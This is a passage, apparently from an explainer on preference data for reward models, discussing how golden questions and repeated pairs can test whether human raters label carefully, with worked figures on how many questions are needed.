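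Raters who got every golden question right were more accurate on the remaining pairs than raters who missed at least one. This gap was larger for golden questions that looked like ordinary pairs than for those that gave explicit instructions, so the ordinary-looking ones were better for identifying good raters. The comparison doesn't show that golden questions made anyone try harder, because people who share the usual preference on clear pairs will tend to share it on other pairs too, whatever their effort.

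### Testing raters when no answer is agreed

Liu, Cai and colleagues say golden questions should have certain answers and resemble the rest of the work. When the answers are certain, far fewer questions are needed to tell a careful rater from one who is guessing. A guesser will get all ten of ten clear questions right only about once in a thousand attempts. But if careful people split 60 to 40 on each question, a careful rater gives the more popular answer 60% of the time and a guesser 50%, so it takes roughly 270 questions to tell them apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction.

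But the two requirements conflict. Pairs with certain answers are usually easy, so a rater can pass by skimming and still miss the hidden errors in harder pairs. A rater who pastes everything into a chatbot will probably pass too, because pairs that are easy for one model are often easy for another.

Choosing questions with a reward model can also build the model's biases into the test. A model that had learned to favour long answers might confidently score the wrong response to the pasta question higher, and Ruth would lose her bonus because she checked the boiling point. Even a 90% match with human labels is too low for a strict test, because a rater who always gave the human label would get 20 out of 20 questions right only 12% of the time. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest having experts filter the model's selection, which would help with questions of fact but not of taste. They recommend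 using between a few tens and about a hundred golden questions, since raters can more easily identify and exploit a small set.

Liu, Wang and colleagues propose comparing raters' choices with their own earlier choices instead of with an expert's. On a pair that divides people 60 to 40, a careful rater agrees with an expert of ordinary tastes only 52% of the time, and a guesser agrees 50% of the time. A careful rater with a firm preference should make the same choice when shown the pair again later, while a guesser will do so only half the time. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 68% of their choices, but that is still much further from 50% than the rate of agreement with an expert.

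Repeated pairs can't replace questions with known answers, though, because a rater who always picks the longer response will pass every repeat, as will a saboteur who always picks the worse one. A project can use repeats where the choice is a matter of taste and verified facts where it depends on accuracy. But a skimming rater has to be likely to miss those facts, and finding them takes the same careful reading that the test is meant to encourage.
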